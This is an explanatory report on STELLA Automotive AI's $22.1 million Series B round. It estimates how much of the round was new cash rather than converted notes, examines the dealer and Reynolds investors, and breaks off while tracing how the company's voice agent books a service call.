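# STELLA Automotive AI's $22.1 Million Series B Financing

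## What did STELLA announce, and what does the company do?

STELLA Automotive AI is a private company in Tampa, Florida, that sells software to car dealerships. Its product is a voice agent, a program that holds spoken conversations and can act in other computer systems. It answers a dealership's phone, books cars in for service and, more recently, calls customers the dealership wants to bring back. On 3 August 2026, the company announced that it had closed a $22.1 million Series B financing round. Maroone USA, a dealership group and early customer, led the round. The Presidio Group, an investment bank that specializes in car retailing, was the exclusive financial adviser.

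Zulovich (2026), in *STELLA Automotive AI gains $22.1M in Series B financing*, reported the deal a day later for the trade publication Auto Remarketing, working from Presidio's news release. STELLA said the money would go to commercial expansion, "go-to-market initiatives" (roughly, marketing and sales) and product development. The first two are hard to tell apart, since both involve signing up more dealerships, and the company didn't say how much it would spend on any of the three. Not all of the $22.1 million was new cash, because it includes convertible notes, which are loans that investors had made to STELLA earlier and that now turned into shares.

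Young companies whose revenue does not yet cover their costs often make up the difference by selling new shares, in rounds a year or two apart. A small seed round usually comes first, followed by a Series A and a Series B. The letters mark the order and have no legal definition, but investors commonly read a Series B as money for growth, raised by a company that has some paying customers and wants many more. Investors in these rounds normally receive preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before founders and employees get anything if the company is sold. Investors who pay an amount *I* for new shares in a company worth *V* beforehand own *I* / (*V* + *I*) of it afterwards. So $22.1 million would buy about 31% of a company worth $50 million, and about 10% of one worth $200 million. These valuations are hypothetical, because STELLA has not published its own. STELLA previously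 raised a $19.7 million Series A in 2024, which the Presidio Group also arranged.

### What the announcement left out

STELLA and Presidio did not disclose the company's valuation, its revenue, how many dealerships use its software, or how much of the $22.1 million was new money. They named one investor, Maroone USA.

Under US securities law, a company that sells shares privately must notify the Securities and Exchange Commission on a Form D within 15 days of the first sale. Rich Sands, STELLA's chief executive, signed Stella Automotive AI's *Form D Notice of Exempt Offering of Securities* on 16 June 2026, for a share sale that had begun on 1 June. The form does not mention "Series B", but the amount, the timing and the presence of a Presidio subsidiary as paid intermediary leave little doubt that this is the same round. By then, STELLA had sold $21,994,745 in shares to 29 investors, out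 of $25,996,596 on offer. The total announced in August is only about $100,000 higher, so STELLA had sold nearly all of the shares seven weeks before the announcement, and most of the remaining $4 million apparently had not sold by the time of the announcement.

Form D also has a box for revenue, with broad ranges from none to more than $100 million. STELLA chose the option not to disclose, as many private companies do, so little can be inferred from that choice. The form has no field for a valuation or the names of ordinary investors, and STELLA added no note separating cash from converted loans.

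Older publicity does not fill the gap. In its release on the 2023 seed round, the Presidio Group described dealer groups adding STELLA to their stores "every week" and "tens of thousands of customer calls", without saying over what period. It used almost the same sentence in the Series A release of May 2024 and again that December, when it announced an $11 million convertible loan and quoted Sands on the company's "rapid customer and revenue growth". The figure did not change over nineteen months of rapid growth, so it is boilerplate and no guide to the size of the business. The company also did not publish figures soon after the financing. Zulovich (2026), in *STELLA Automotive AI hires new VP of operations*, quoted Sands at the end of August on how STELLA continued to "rapidly expand our operations", but gave no count of customers.

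Numa, a rival, disclosed more when it raised $45 million in November 2026. *AI startup Numa raises $45 million* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported a valuation of $500 million and more than 1,500 dealerships as customers, and *Numa raises $45M to put AI agents to work in car dealerships* (Popa, 2026) gave the same number of dealerships. A start-up with numbers like those has good reason to publish them, so STELLA's silence about its own is evidence that they are smaller. The evidence is weak, because a company that sells to its own shareholders may have other reasons to keep its prices and customer list private.

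### How a dealership earns money, and who picks up the phone

Most of these dealerships are franchised, meaning they are independent businesses that have a contract with a manufacturer to sell its new cars and do its warranty repairs. The sales department sells new and used cars and also earns money from the loans, insurance and extended warranties it arranges for buyers. The service department maintains and repairs cars and sells parts.

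Car sales bring in most of a dealership's revenue, but the margin on a new car is thin. Service work has a much higher margin, so it contributes a far larger share of gross profit than of revenue. In a hypothetical example, a dealership that buys a new car for $43,000 and sells it for $45,000 keeps $2,000, a little over 4% of the price. On a $400 brake job that costs it $160 in parts and technicians' pay, it keeps $240, or 60%, so eight or nine brake jobs earn as much as the car. Many service jobs begin with a phone call, and once the manufacturer's warranty has run out, a customer who can't get through can call an independent garage instead.

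A call to a dealership usually first reaches a receptionist or a recorded menu that routes it to sales or service. Service calls then go to the service advisors, who also check in cars at the counter, often during the morning hour when the phone is busiest. Many dealerships instead send these calls to a business development center (BDC), an in-house or contracted team that answers calls, books appointments and follows up with customers. BDC staff also make outbound calls, such as reminders that a service is due, and answering inbound calls leaves them less time for that work.

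STELLA built its early sales pitch on this conflict. In *STELLA™ Automotive AI Launches Comprehensive Digital Voice Assistant* (2022), the company offered software that would take every incoming call at a lower cost than employees or an outsourced BDC, and it argued that the BDC could then concentrate on calling customers. Auto Remarketing's *STELLA Automotive AI adds 10 to national sales & dealer logistics teams* similarly presents STELLA as a solution for dealers who could not find enough staff. In the August 2026 announcement, as Auto Remarketing reported, STELLA promoted a tool called Catalyst that also makes outbound contact with customers, the work it had earlier proposed for BDC staff.

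A person or program taking a service call needs two pieces of software to book the appointment. The dealer management system (DMS) is the dealership's main software and holds its customer, vehicle, repair and accounting records. Reynolds and Reynolds, a long-established DMS supplier, is also a shareholder in STELLA. The service scheduler is the workshop's calendar. It shows which hours are free, how long a given job takes and whether a loan car is available, and it may be part of the DMS or a separate product from another vendor. The person or program looks up the caller and the car in the DMS, finds a free slot in the scheduler and enters the appointment. When the car arrives, a service advisor opens a repair order, which is the record of that visit, and staff add the work done, the parts used and the amount charged.

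A voice agent that cannot read and write in these systems can do little more than take messages, which is why nearly every STELLA release mentions connections to other companies' software. In September 2022 the company also joined Standards for Technology in Automotive Retail, an industry body for technical standards (STAR, 2022). The number of booked appointments doesn't show how much money the software brings in, because some customers cancel or fail to turn up and others would have booked anyway. To find out, a dealership has to follow each booking through to a repair order.

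### From Telepathy Labs to a separate company

STELLA began as a sideline for its founder, Josselyn Boudett, who had set up Telepathy Labs, also a Tampa company, in 2016 to develop conversational software for large businesses in general. Manning reported in *Still in stealth mode, Tampa artificial intelligence firm raises $6.6 million* that the early money came from nearly 90 investors, most of them friends and family and none of them institutions.

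Telepathy Labs turned to car retailing in late 2020, when it decided it could simplify the booking of service appointments. In March 2021 it began its first pilot at Bayside BMW, a dealership in the New York suburbs. The manager there, Doug Foss, worried that customers would dislike talking to an AI and that the software would struggle with the area's many accents, which the dealership's own staff sometimes had trouble understanding. By the company's account, the pilot went well enough for Telepathy Labs (2022) to announce a public launch on 3 February 2022, with the software already in use at "dozens of franchised dealerships". That phrase, now nearly five years old, is the closest STELLA's early publicity comes to a customer count.

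The first product handled service bookings only. Dealerships that had tried it asked for a product for the reception desk, and thirteen days after the launch STELLA released a second one that took all incoming calls, for sales as well as service. The company showed both in March 2022 at the National Automobile Dealers Association's annual convention in Las Vegas, which is probably why some accounts, including STAR's, date the launch to that show instead of February.

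In February 2022 STELLA was still a division of Telepathy Labs. The present company, Stella Automotive AI, Inc., is a Delaware corporation formed the same year. According to Creative Collaboration's *Stella Automotive AI hires Rich Sands as CEO* (2023), Telepathy Labs launched it as a separate business that held an exclusive license to Telepathy Labs' conversational technology. A company that licenses its core technology depends on the license's terms, especially how long it lasts and who can end it. In the 2026 announcement STELLA called its conversational AI "proprietary", which could describe either software it has since written itself or Telepathy Labs' software under an exclusive license. Outsiders cannot tell from the announcement which of the two the new shareholders have invested in.

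Boudett ran the new company at first and spent 2022 building a sales force. Sherri Eidenberg joined in June as vice president of US dealer sales, and the company then hired ten more people for sales and installation. At least five of the ten had worked at Cox Automotive, a large supplier of software and services to dealers.

Sands succeeded the founder, Boudett, as chief executive on 26 May 2023, a few weeks after the seed round closed, and the company announced the change in mid-June. He had been an information technology manager at Ford, then executive director of automotive at the research firm J.D. Power, then an independent consultant. The company disclosed in STELLA Automotive AI's *STELLA™ Automotive AI Announces Rich Sands as Chief Executive Officer* (2023) that he was also a strategic adviser to Presidio. Boudett stayed on as chair but apparently left that role later. A Form D has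 to name every director and executive officer, and STELLA's June 2026 filing lists five directors, not including Boudett. It lists Sands as an officer but not as a director.

Sands has since hired managers with long careers in larger companies. Bob Haeffner became chief financial officer and vice president of operations in January 2025 (STELLA Automotive AI, *STELLA AI Announces Bob Haeffner as New CFO/VP of Operations*, 2025). He had spent 18 years at JM Family Enterprises, a Florida group, including two as finance chief of its Toyota distributor. In September 2025 STELLA Automotive AI (2025) named Fred Seidelman chief technology officer. Seidelman had run a technology department of 450 people at the marketing agency MRM, and before that had helped to build RouteOne, a car-loan platform jointly owned by the finance companies of Ford, Toyota and other manufacturers. Both jobs involved making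 one system work for many large clients rather than developing speech technology, which is closer to the problem STELLA faces in trying to connect its software to thousands of dealerships.

In the most recent of these appointments, Jennifer Powell became STELLA's vice president of operations in late August 2026, three and a half weeks after the financing. She had also worked at MRM, as executive vice president of program management and operations. Her new title had been half of Haeffner's. STELLA did not say whether Powell was taking over that half, but it had still listed Haeffner as an executive officer in June.

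## How much of the $22.1 million was new money?

Probably half or less of the $22.1 million was new money, though any figure is an estimate. The company borrowed $11 million through convertible notes in December 2024. If all of those notes turned into shares in the Series B, the new money came to at most $11.1 million, and a moderate interest rate on the notes would bring it closer to $10 million.

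Only new money can pay for the expansion that STELLA announced. The company had received the borrowed $11 million about a year and a half before the round and had presumably spent much of it. Converting the notes meant that STELLA no longer had to repay that money, but it brought in no cash.

### Four financings in a little over three years

STELLA has announced four financings since it became a separate company, and convertible notes played a part in every one.

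| Announced | Financing | Amount | What the amount includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Seed round | Not disclosed | Convertible notes only |
| May 2024 | Series A | $19.7 million | New money and converted notes |
| December 2024 | Convertible loan | $11 million | Convertible notes only |
| August 2026 | Series B | $22.1 million | New money and converted notes |

The company has twice borrowed on notes and then converted them into shares during a share sale twelve to eighteen months later.

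In its release on the seed round, the Presidio Group named four of the lenders, including Maroone USA and Presidio itself, but gave no amount. The notes that converted in the Series A a year later almost certainly came from this seed round. If so, the $19.7 million already includes the seed money, and adding it separately to STELLA's total funding would count it twice.

The Presidio Group described the Series A as "oversubscribed", meaning investors wanted more shares than STELLA had planned to sell. Seven months later, the company borrowed another $11 million. According to the Presidio Group, the loan would help STELLA bring dealerships onto the software faster, hire staff, including senior managers, and develop the product. These plans don't explain why STELLA needed more money so soon after an oversubscribed round. It may have been spending faster than planned, or existing investors may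 have wanted to put in more. Most of the lenders described in the release were already investors, which fits either explanation.

A convertible note suits both situations, because it lets a company take money without first agreeing on a new share price.

### How a convertible note turns into shares

An investor who buys a convertible note lends the company a sum, called the principal, which earns interest until a maturity date. When the company next sells shares to investors, the lender normally receives shares instead of repayment. Contracts often make this conversion automatic once the company has raised a set minimum of new money. If the company doesn't complete such a sale before the maturity date, it has to repay the loan or persuade its lenders to wait.

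The number of shares that a lender receives follows from a short formula:

shares = (principal + interest) / conversion price

The conversion price is usually lower than the price new investors pay, because the lender took a risk on the company earlier. A note can lower the price with a discount, which takes a fixed percentage off the new investors' price. It can also set a valuation cap, which limits the company value used to calculate the lender's price, however highly the new investors value the company. The capped price is the cap divided by the number of shares that existed before the round, though contracts differ on which shares to count. If a note has both a discount and a cap, the lender usually gets the lower price.

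A hypothetical company has 10 million shares. New investors value it at $50 million before investing, so they pay $5 a share. An earlier investor lent it $100,000 at 8% simple interest, and after 18 months the company owes $112,000. If that debt converts at the full $5 price, the lender receives 22,400 shares. With a 20% discount, the conversion price is $4 and the lender receives 28,000 shares. With a $30 million valuation cap instead, the price is $3 and the lender receives about 37,300 shares.

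A 20% discount therefore produces 25% more shares. The extra shares cost the company no cash, but they leave each of the other shareholders with a smaller part of the company.

Converted notes make the size of a financing round ambiguous. At $5 each, the lender's 28,000 shares are worth $140,000, though the company received only $100,000. The company could count this note as $100,000, $112,000 or $140,000 when it announces the round, and there is no standard rule for which figure a press release should use. Lawyers often put converted notes into a separate class of shares with a lower issue price. The total paid for all the shares then includes this note at $112,000, which is the principal plus interest, without the extra value from the discount.

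### Estimating STELLA's new money

The Presidio Group published no interest rate, discount, cap or maturity date for the December 2024 notes. The table below uses illustrative terms, 8% simple interest and a 20% discount, to show how much they could change the estimate of new money. It assumes that the full $11 million converted and that the notes ran for 18 months, until STELLA began selling the new shares in June 2026.

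| How STELLA counted the notes | Notes in the total | New money |
|---|---|---|
| Principal only | $11.0 million | $11.1 million |
| Principal plus interest | $12.3 million | $9.8 million |
| Shares issued at a discount, counted at the full price | $15.4 million | $6.7 million |

If interest ran for 20 months instead, up to the August announcement, the notes would count for about $12.47 million with interest, or $15.6 million at the full share price, leaving about $9.6 million or $6.5 million in new money. The choice of date affects the estimate much less than whether STELLA counted the discount. Companies often leave the discount out, so close to $10 million is the most reasonable guess under these terms.

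A low valuation cap could reduce the figure further. If the lenders paid only 56% of the new investors' price and STELLA counted their shares at the full price, the notes alone would account for the entire $22.1 million. Auto Remarketing reported that the round also included new money, so this cannot have happened.

The estimate could also be too low. Presidio referred to notes "that converted", so some notes may not have converted. If only half of the principal had converted, with no interest, new money would be $16.6 million. This seems unlikely because investors who put in cash for growth do not want the company to spend it on repaying old loans. They also usually want the old lenders to become shareholders, so that those lenders do not have to be repaid before them if the company fails.

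More plausibly, the new money could be less than estimated because STELLA could have issued more notes after December 2024. Companies often borrow small amounts from existing investors while they prepare a share sale, and they don't always announce it. Every extra $1 million of notes included in the Series B would reduce the new money by at least $1 million.

If STELLA spent exactly the amount of the December loan, evenly, over the 18 months until June 2026, it would have used about $610,000 a month beyond what its customers paid. At that rate, $11.1 million would last 18 months, $9.8 million would last 16 and $6.7 million only 11. The true rate could well be higher, because STELLA may also have had cash left from the Series A, and it has said it wants to expand. On the less favourable assumptions, the company would be looking for money again in the second half of 2027, if not sooner.

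### What the June 2026 filing adds

The best independent check on the press releases is Stella Automotive AI's *Form D* from June, which also gives the type of security and the commissions:

| Item | What STELLA reported |
|---|---|
| First sale | 1 June 2026 |
| Type of security | Equity |
| Amount offered | $25,996,596 |
| Amount sold | $21,994,745 |
| Amount remaining | $4,001,851 |
| Investors so far | 29 |
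| Sales commissions | $209,870 |
| Finders' fees | $0 |

STELLA ticked "equity" but not "debt" on the filing, and marked it as a new notice rather than an amendment. The filing therefore covers the 2026 sale of shares, not the December 2024 loan or the Series A. Those would belong in separate notices if STELLA used the same legal exemption for them.

The company's filer number, 1980116, is a clue to the earliest of these. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) assigns filer numbers roughly in sequence, and a company needs one before it can file anything with the agency. STELLA's falls among numbers from around the middle of 2023. The company probably registered then to report its seed notes, and a notice from that time would show how much they raised.

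The SEC's *Filing and Amending a Form D Notice* (2017) defines the date of first sale as the day the first investor is irrevocably committed to invest. Sands signed STELLA's notice 15 days after that date, so investors had taken up almost the whole Series B within about two weeks. That speed would be impressive if all the money were new, but less so if around half of it came from notes, which typically all convert on the day the new shares are first sold.

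#### Do the $22 million in the filing include converted notes?

A lender who exchanges a note for shares buys them with something other than money. According to SEC staff answers reproduced by PwC (2009), a company should value such non-cash payments in good faith. It can explain its valuation in the clarification boxes of the SEC's *Form D* (2024), which STELLA left empty.

The $21,994,745 in STELLA's June Form D almost certainly included notes as well as cash. If it had been cash alone, the $22.1 million announced in August would have left only about $100,000 for notes, but STELLA had borrowed $11 million. The filing therefore confirms the size of the round but cannot show how much of it was cash.

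#### How many of the 29 investors were already lenders?

The number of investors is more informative. According to the SEC staff answers, it includes everyone who has bought in the offering so far. In December 2024, the Presidio Group described the lenders as Reynolds and Reynolds, more than 15 dealership groups that had already invested, and two new groups, Sheehy Auto Stores and Butler Automotive Group. That is at least 19 lenders. If they all converted their loans, at most ten of the 29 Series B investors had not lent money first.

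This count of names shows little about how much each investor put in. Some lenders may have added cash when their notes converted, and one newcomer could have put in more than all the others. A dealership group can also invest through several companies, which would raise the count. Still, the count suggests that the Series B drew mainly on existing backers.

The list of states in the filing is weak evidence for the same conclusion. STELLA had to disclose where Presidio's brokerage subsidiary, Presidio Merchant Partners, had approached investors, and it listed ten states, from California to Virginia. The list does not include Ohio, where Reynolds and Reynolds has its head office. Reynolds led the December loan, so it may have let its notes convert without being asked for new money, but it could equally have dealt with STELLA directly.

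#### Can the commission reveal the split?

STELLA reported $209,870 in sales commissions, all to Presidio Merchant Partners, or a little under 1% of the $22.1 million in shares sold. Brokers who place shares in small private companies commonly charge several percent of the money they bring in, so Presidio may have earned its commission only on new cash. Under the principal-plus-interest assumption, new money would be $9.7 million and the commission rate 2.2%. If STELLA also counted the discount, new money would be $6.6 million and the rate 3.2%.

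Calculating the new cash from the commission requires the commission rate, which neither company has published. Presidio also had reasons to charge less than usual. It had lent STELLA money in the seed round, and its chief executive, Brodie Cobb, is one of STELLA's directors. The commission is consistent with a large share of converted notes, but also with a discounted rate.

STELLA reported on the form that none of the proceeds would go to its executives or directors. That rules out, for example, using the new money to pay them bonuses or buy their shares. The entry covers only payments to the people named in the form, so it does not conflict with the commission to Cobb's firm.

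#### Why there is no final tally

A Form D describes a sale at the time of filing, often while the sale is still going on. When the SEC revised the form, one commenter proposed that companies instead report their sales after an offering had closed. The SEC rejected this in *Electronic Filing and Revision of Form D* (2008) because it wanted regulators to see the information early enough to act on it.

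Companies also don't have to amend a notice when only the amount sold or the number of investors changes, so STELLA could go from $21,994,745 in June to $22.1 million in August without another filing. The $4 million left unsold in June is not proof of weak demand, since a company may offer more than it expects to sell. Still, the Series B looks less heavily subscribed than the Series A. STELLA announced a total about 15% below the amount on offer, and Auto Remarketing's account does not mention oversubscription.

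Before 2008, companies also had to report how they would use the proceeds. The SEC removed most of those questions because many companies, if not most, answered only "working capital" or "general corporate purposes". It kept the ones about commissions and payments to insiders, so the filing lists Presidio's $209,870 but omits how STELLA will spend the other $21.8 million and how much of it was already spent.

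### How much has STELLA raised in all?

The three published amounts, $19.7 million, $11 million and $22.1 million, add up to $52.8 million. If the December notes converted, that total includes the same $11 million twice, once as a loan and once as part of the Series B, and removing the duplicate leaves $41.8 million.

Even $41.8 million may overstate the cash that STELLA received, because interest and discounts can increase the size of a round without adding cash. The total falls to about $40.5 million with interest at the illustrative 8%, and to $37.4 million if STELLA also counted a 20% discount. The notes that converted in the Series A probably carried interest too, which would lower the total slightly more. The total could be much above $41.8 million only if a large part of the December notes did not convert. Investors have probably put roughly $40 million into STELLA since 2023.

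Some companies state how much of a round is new money. Three weeks after STELLA's announcement, Stability AI (2026), which sells AI tools to creative professionals, announced a Series B of $76 million "in new capital". It also said it had raised $232 million in total under its current chief executive, including two share sales and convertible notes. STELLA and Presidio could have published the same two numbers but did not. The omission is weak evidence of the size of the cash portion, however, because Presidio had described the Series A in almost the same words two years earlier, also without a split.

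Databases of private companies are not a reliable way to find out how much of the $22.1 million was new. Premier Alts, a website that collects funding figures, reports that STELLA had raised $106.8 million by December 2024, but the financings announced by then total $30.7 million. The site lists no rounds that would account for the difference, and it classes the $11 million loan as a late-stage venture capital round.

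## Who are the investors, and what do they gain?

All the investors that STELLA and Presidio have named do business in car retailing. They run dealerships, sell software to them or advise them on deals. Neither company has named a conventional venture capital fund, which would invest only for financial return. Most of STELLA's backers are strategic investors, meaning they also have a business interest in the company, for example as customers or partners. They therefore know the product unusually well and have reasons to support it that have little to do with the value of their shares.

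### The dealership groups

Most of the known investors are dealership groups, companies that own several dealerships.

| Announced | Dealership investors named for the first time |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Maroone USA, Pohanka Automotive Group, Czubay Family Enterprises |
| May 2024 | Bowers Automotive Group, Flow Automotive, Ford Family Investments, MBB Auto Group, MileOne Autogroup, Mills Automotive Group, OREMOR Automotive Group, Qvale Auto Group, West Herr Auto Group |
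| December 2024 | Sheehy Auto Stores, Butler Automotive Group |

The list is incomplete. The Presidio Group wrote in December 2024 that more than 15 existing dealer investors had joined the convertible loan, but it had named only twelve by then, so at least four remain unidentified.

Some of the early investors were influential among other dealers. Geoffrey Pohanka, who chairs the Pohanka group, was the 2023 chairman of the National Automobile Dealers Association, the industry's main trade body. Czubay Family Enterprises is a smaller investor. Ken Czubay, a partner in the dealership group Phil Smith Auto Group, described it as his family's "small investment vehicle", Creative Collaboration reported.

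Maroone USA has had the most prominent role. It lent STELLA money in the 2023 seed round and led the Series B three years later. A lead investor usually negotiates the share price and main terms, which the others then accept. It often puts in the most money too, but STELLA has not said how much came from Maroone. Auto Remarketing quoted the group's chief executive, Michael Maroone, on having "seen firsthand" the software's effect on customer engagement and productivity, but he gave no figures. It is unclear whether Maroone's dealerships started using the software before or after the group first invested.

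Besides the shares, these groups gain some influence over what STELLA builds. Keith Style, a managing director at Presidio, called the arrangement "symbiotic" in 2024 because dealers who use the software can quickly tell STELLA what is wrong with it and what they want next. The groups may also get lower prices or earlier access to new features, but no one has disclosed such terms.

A dealership group could gain overall from an investment that fails. Suppose, hypothetically, that a group has 20 dealerships and the software saves each of them $2,000 a month after its cost, or $480,000 a year in total. The group puts $500,000 into a round that keeps STELLA in business for two more years, after which the shares are worthless. It has lost $500,000 and saved $960,000. The argument is weaker if the group could have switched to a rival with similar savings, or relied on the other investors to keep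 STELLA in business. So business aims could explain why a dealer would accept a somewhat high share price, but probably not a very high one.

### Presidio's four roles

Presidio has been STELLA's exclusive financial adviser since the product came to market in 2022, and was also one of the seed lenders. Its chief executive, Brodie Cobb, is a STELLA director, and Sands used to advise Presidio.

These roles give Presidio slightly different incentives. As a broker, it earns a commission when a share sale closes, and if it still holds the stake from its seed notes, it benefits from a high share price. But the buyers are dealers, whom Presidio also advises when they buy or sell dealerships, and they would be unhappy if it brought them an overpriced investment. Presidio therefore has a reason to be careful about which companies it brings to them, so its involvement counts somewhat in STELLA's favor.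 Its public praise counts for much less. In 2023 The Presidio Group quoted Cobb as saying that STELLA makes dealerships "more efficient and profitable almost overnight", but gave no evidence for the claim.

Presidio found the dealer investors through what it called its "deep relationships within the dealer community", and some of them have backed the same companies before. When Orbee (2023), another supplier of technology to dealerships, announced a $4 million Series A, Presidio was again the exclusive adviser, and Flow and Pohanka were among the existing investors. More than a dozen dealership groups invested in STELLA, but their decisions should not be counted as independent judgments if many of them heard about it from the same bank and from one another.

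### Is a customer's investment a good sign?

Maroone's decision to lead a round after three years as an investor is modest evidence that the software works, though better evidence than anything its chief executive said in the announcement. A dealership group can check its own calls and appointments, while a venture fund has to ask dealers, who may be too polite to criticize the software. A dealership group that is unhappy can also cancel the software and decline to invest again.

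However, an existing investor that leads a new round is partly protecting its earlier stake, and the price it agrees to has not been tested by an investor without one. STELLA could have answered this objection by naming a new investor that had put in a large sum.

Research on corporate venture capital, in which established companies buy minority stakes in start-ups, gives some support to the optimistic view. In *The Determinants of Corporate Venture Capital Success*, Gompers and Lerner (2000) used a database of 32,364 investments in private US start-ups between 1983 and 1994, including 2,032 by companies and 17,067 by independent venture funds. They checked what had become of the start-ups by spring 1998. They also read the corporate investors' annual reports to see whether a start-up had a "strategic fit" with its investor, meaning that its business was directly related to one of the investor's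 own.

| Type of investment | Start-up went public | Start-up liquidated |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate, with a strategic fit | 39.3% | 14.7% |
| All corporate | 35.1% | 14.6% |
| Independent venture fund | 30.6% | 18.7% |

Some of the gap could exist because companies tend to invest in later rounds, when a start-up has already survived its riskiest years. Gompers and Lerner therefore adjusted for the round, the start-up's age, its industry and several other differences. Corporate investments still did better, but only those with a strategic fit. The result also held when they counted indirect links as a fit, including the kind closest to that of STELLA's dealers, where the investor might become the start-up's customer.

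The study does not establish whether the corporate investors helped the start-ups or were just good at choosing them. This matters little to an outsider judging STELLA, since either would be encouraging. The bigger problem is that the study's investors were mainly large companies with professional investment staff, and a family-owned dealership group may be less selective.

In the same study, Gompers and Lerner found, less reassuringly, that corporate investors paid more for their shares than other investors did. The premium was no larger for those with a strategic fit, even though they had the most to gain from the business relationship. Whatever the reason for the premium, a round led by a strategic investor is weaker evidence of a company's worth than one led by an independent fund. This matters less for STELLA, which has not published a valuation.

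Newer research raises a different worry, that a start-up may adapt too closely to its backers' needs. Berger, Calligaris and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate venture capital and start-up innovation in the digital age*, followed 240 corporate investors and more than 44,000 start-ups. After a corporate investment, start-ups filed fewer patents than comparable ones with ordinary venture backing, although other inventors cited their patents more often. OECD's *What is corporate venture capital and why does it matter?* (2026) suggests one explanation is that start-ups adapt their technology to the investor's products and give up more independent ideas. Patents are a poor measure of a company that books service appointments by phone, but something similar could happen with its features. Large dealership groups with their own call centers may ask for features that a single dealership doesn't need.

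STELLA can't rely on its shareholders' business for long. The United States has roughly 17,000 franchised dealerships. If the groups that have invested own 400 of them, which is only a guess, that is a little over 2%. To grow, STELLA has to sell to their competitors, and a dealer might hesitate to route customers' calls through a company that a local competitor partly owns. Shareholders don't normally get access to data from a company's other customers, and there is no public case of a dealer refusing STELLA for this reason, but rival vendors have good reason to raise the concern.

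Investor-customers also make any revenue figures STELLA publishes later harder to interpret. If a group invests $1 million and pays $300,000 a year for the software, some of its investment is effectively counted as sales. Those sales reflect real demand if the group would have bought the software without investing. An acquirer or later investor would want to see how fast revenue was growing among dealerships with no stake in the company.

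### Reynolds and Reynolds, partner and possible competitor

Reynolds joined the Series A in May 2024 and led the $11 million loan that December. Its interest differs from the dealers' because it sells software to dealerships. Its president, Chris Walsh, argued in The Presidio Group's Series A release that the data available to an AI tool would determine how useful the tool was. Reynolds holds a lot of such data through its dealer management system, and STELLA had a voice agent that could use it.

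Three months after investing, Reynolds launched Spark AI, a shared store of dealership data for its AI products, and four tools that use it, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Reynolds Unveils Spark AI for Smarter Tools* (2024). None of the four answered the phone, but in January 2025 Reynolds introduced Appointment AI, which books service visits by telephone. Reynolds and Reynolds' *Reynolds Partners with STELLA AI to Unveil a Powerful New AI Tool* (2025) describes it as the result of a partnership with STELLA. Reynolds got a voice product without having to develop all of it, and STELLA got access to Reynolds' customers.

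Since then the overlap between the two companies has grown. Reynolds and Reynolds' *Intelligence at Every Touchpoint*, an overview of its AI products in 2026, includes Call Routing AI, which answers incoming calls and directs them to the right person. It also includes Engagement AI, one of the original four tools, which texts people who have inquired online and tries to book sales appointments with them. STELLA also sells call answering and follow-up on sales inquiries. Call Routing AI may use STELLA's technology, but Reynolds does not say who developed it. The overview does not credit STELLA for Appointment AI either, so we cannot infer from the missing credit whether Call Routing AI uses STELLA's technology.

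#### Is STELLA's technology in Rey?

Reynolds' own AI agent, Rey, probably doesn't compete with STELLA's, because Rey helps a dealership's staff, whereas STELLA's agent talks to its customers. Reynolds announced Rey in August 2025, according to CBT News' *Reynolds introduces Rey, its cutting-edge AI agent for dealerships, at Amplify* (2025), and showed it at the dealers' convention the following winter. Reynolds and Reynolds' *Rey AI* gives examples of what an employee might ask: which cars to buy at auction, how long the parts department takes to answer service tickets, or how to void a repair order. Rey can also produce sales reports, find help videos and connect the employee to Reynolds' support team.

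None of this requires software that can hold a phone conversation, which is what STELLA would contribute. Reynolds and Reynolds' *Reynolds Unveils Rey, Its Cutting-Edge AI Agent, at NADA 2026* (2026) attributes Rey's abilities to Spark AI and does not mention STELLA. The omission alone would be weak evidence that Rey does not use STELLA's software, but it is consistent with what Rey does.

Rey could matter more to STELLA later. Reynolds and Reynolds says it is teaching AI "how to use our software" so that it can take actions as well as answer questions. An agent that can operate the whole system could presumably also book a service appointment, and Reynolds would then need only voice technology for it, from STELLA or another company. Reynolds already has a partnership with Intermedia, a supplier of business phone systems, to feed call activity into Spark AI, where Rey can use it.

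#### The risk of a competitor as shareholder

Start-ups often take money from potential competitors. In *Financial Contracting with Strategic Investors*, Masulis and Nahata examined 177 corporate-backed start-ups that went public between 1996 and 2001. They used a detailed industry directory to compare each start-up's products with those of each of its corporate investors, 273 pairs in all. In 45% of the pairs, the investor's parent company was a potential competitor. Founders seem to have seen the danger, because they gave these investors fewer board seats than investors with complementary products, even after allowing for the size of the stake, and charged them more for their shares.

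An investor could learn a start-up's plans and use them, or steer the start-up away from products that would compete with the investor's own. Masulis and Nahata cite CCBN.com, an internet company that in 2002 accused its largest investor, Thomson, of using confidential information from board meetings to compete against it. Their sample contains only start-ups successful enough to go public, so it can't show how often such an investor ruins one. STELLA and Reynolds haven't published what information or veto rights came with Reynolds' investment. Reynolds' business complements STELLA's, but Reynolds could become a competitor with different incentives if it decided to build its own voice agent.

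There is little sign that Reynolds' stake has put off other software suppliers. In August 2024, three months after Reynolds invested, STELLA announced a partnership with Dealer-FX, which makes software for service departments (*STELLA AI Announces Partnership with Dealer-FX, Transforming Dealership Service Operations*, 2024). Solera, another supplier to dealerships, puts STELLA's name on its own product, *ServiceAgent AI powered by STELLA*. A directory published by Toma, a rival of STELLA, lists connections to CDK and Tekion, which compete with Reynolds in dealer management systems, though the information comes from vendors and public sources. Reynolds' stake could still have hurt STELLA, because a supplier can allow a connection and recommend a different voice agent.

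#### Did Reynolds take part in the Series B?

It probably received shares, because its notes from the December 2024 loan would normally have converted with the others, but it may not have invested any new money.

Auto Remarketing's report on the round does not mention Reynolds, but it names only one of the investors, so Reynolds may still have taken part. However, Presidio's two 2024 releases both named Reynolds in the subheading and quoted Walsh, while the 2026 article quotes only Sands, Maroone and Cobb. STELLA would have had good reason to advertise another large cash investment from a supplier as well known as Reynolds. It seems more likely that Reynolds added little or no cash, though it could also have asked to stay out of the publicity because it was now promoting its own agent.

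## How does the software handle a call?

A voice agent that books service visits has to understand what the customer wants, look up data, and enter it. A mistake at any step can bring the customer in on the wrong day or leave too little time for the repair. STELLA has described what its software does on a call but not how it does it, so parts of the example below are based on how voice agents generally work.

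### One call, from ring to booking

Suppose the owner of a Toyota RAV4 calls her dealership and says she needs an oil change, her brakes squeal, and she would like to come in on Thursday morning.

| Step | What the software reads | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the caller | Incoming phone number, customer records in the DMS | A call log |
| Find the car | The customer's vehicles and past repair orders | Nothing |
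| Turn speech into text | The sound on the line | A transcript |
| Work out the request | The transcript and the customer's record | Action (book), jobs (oil change, brake noise), preferred time |
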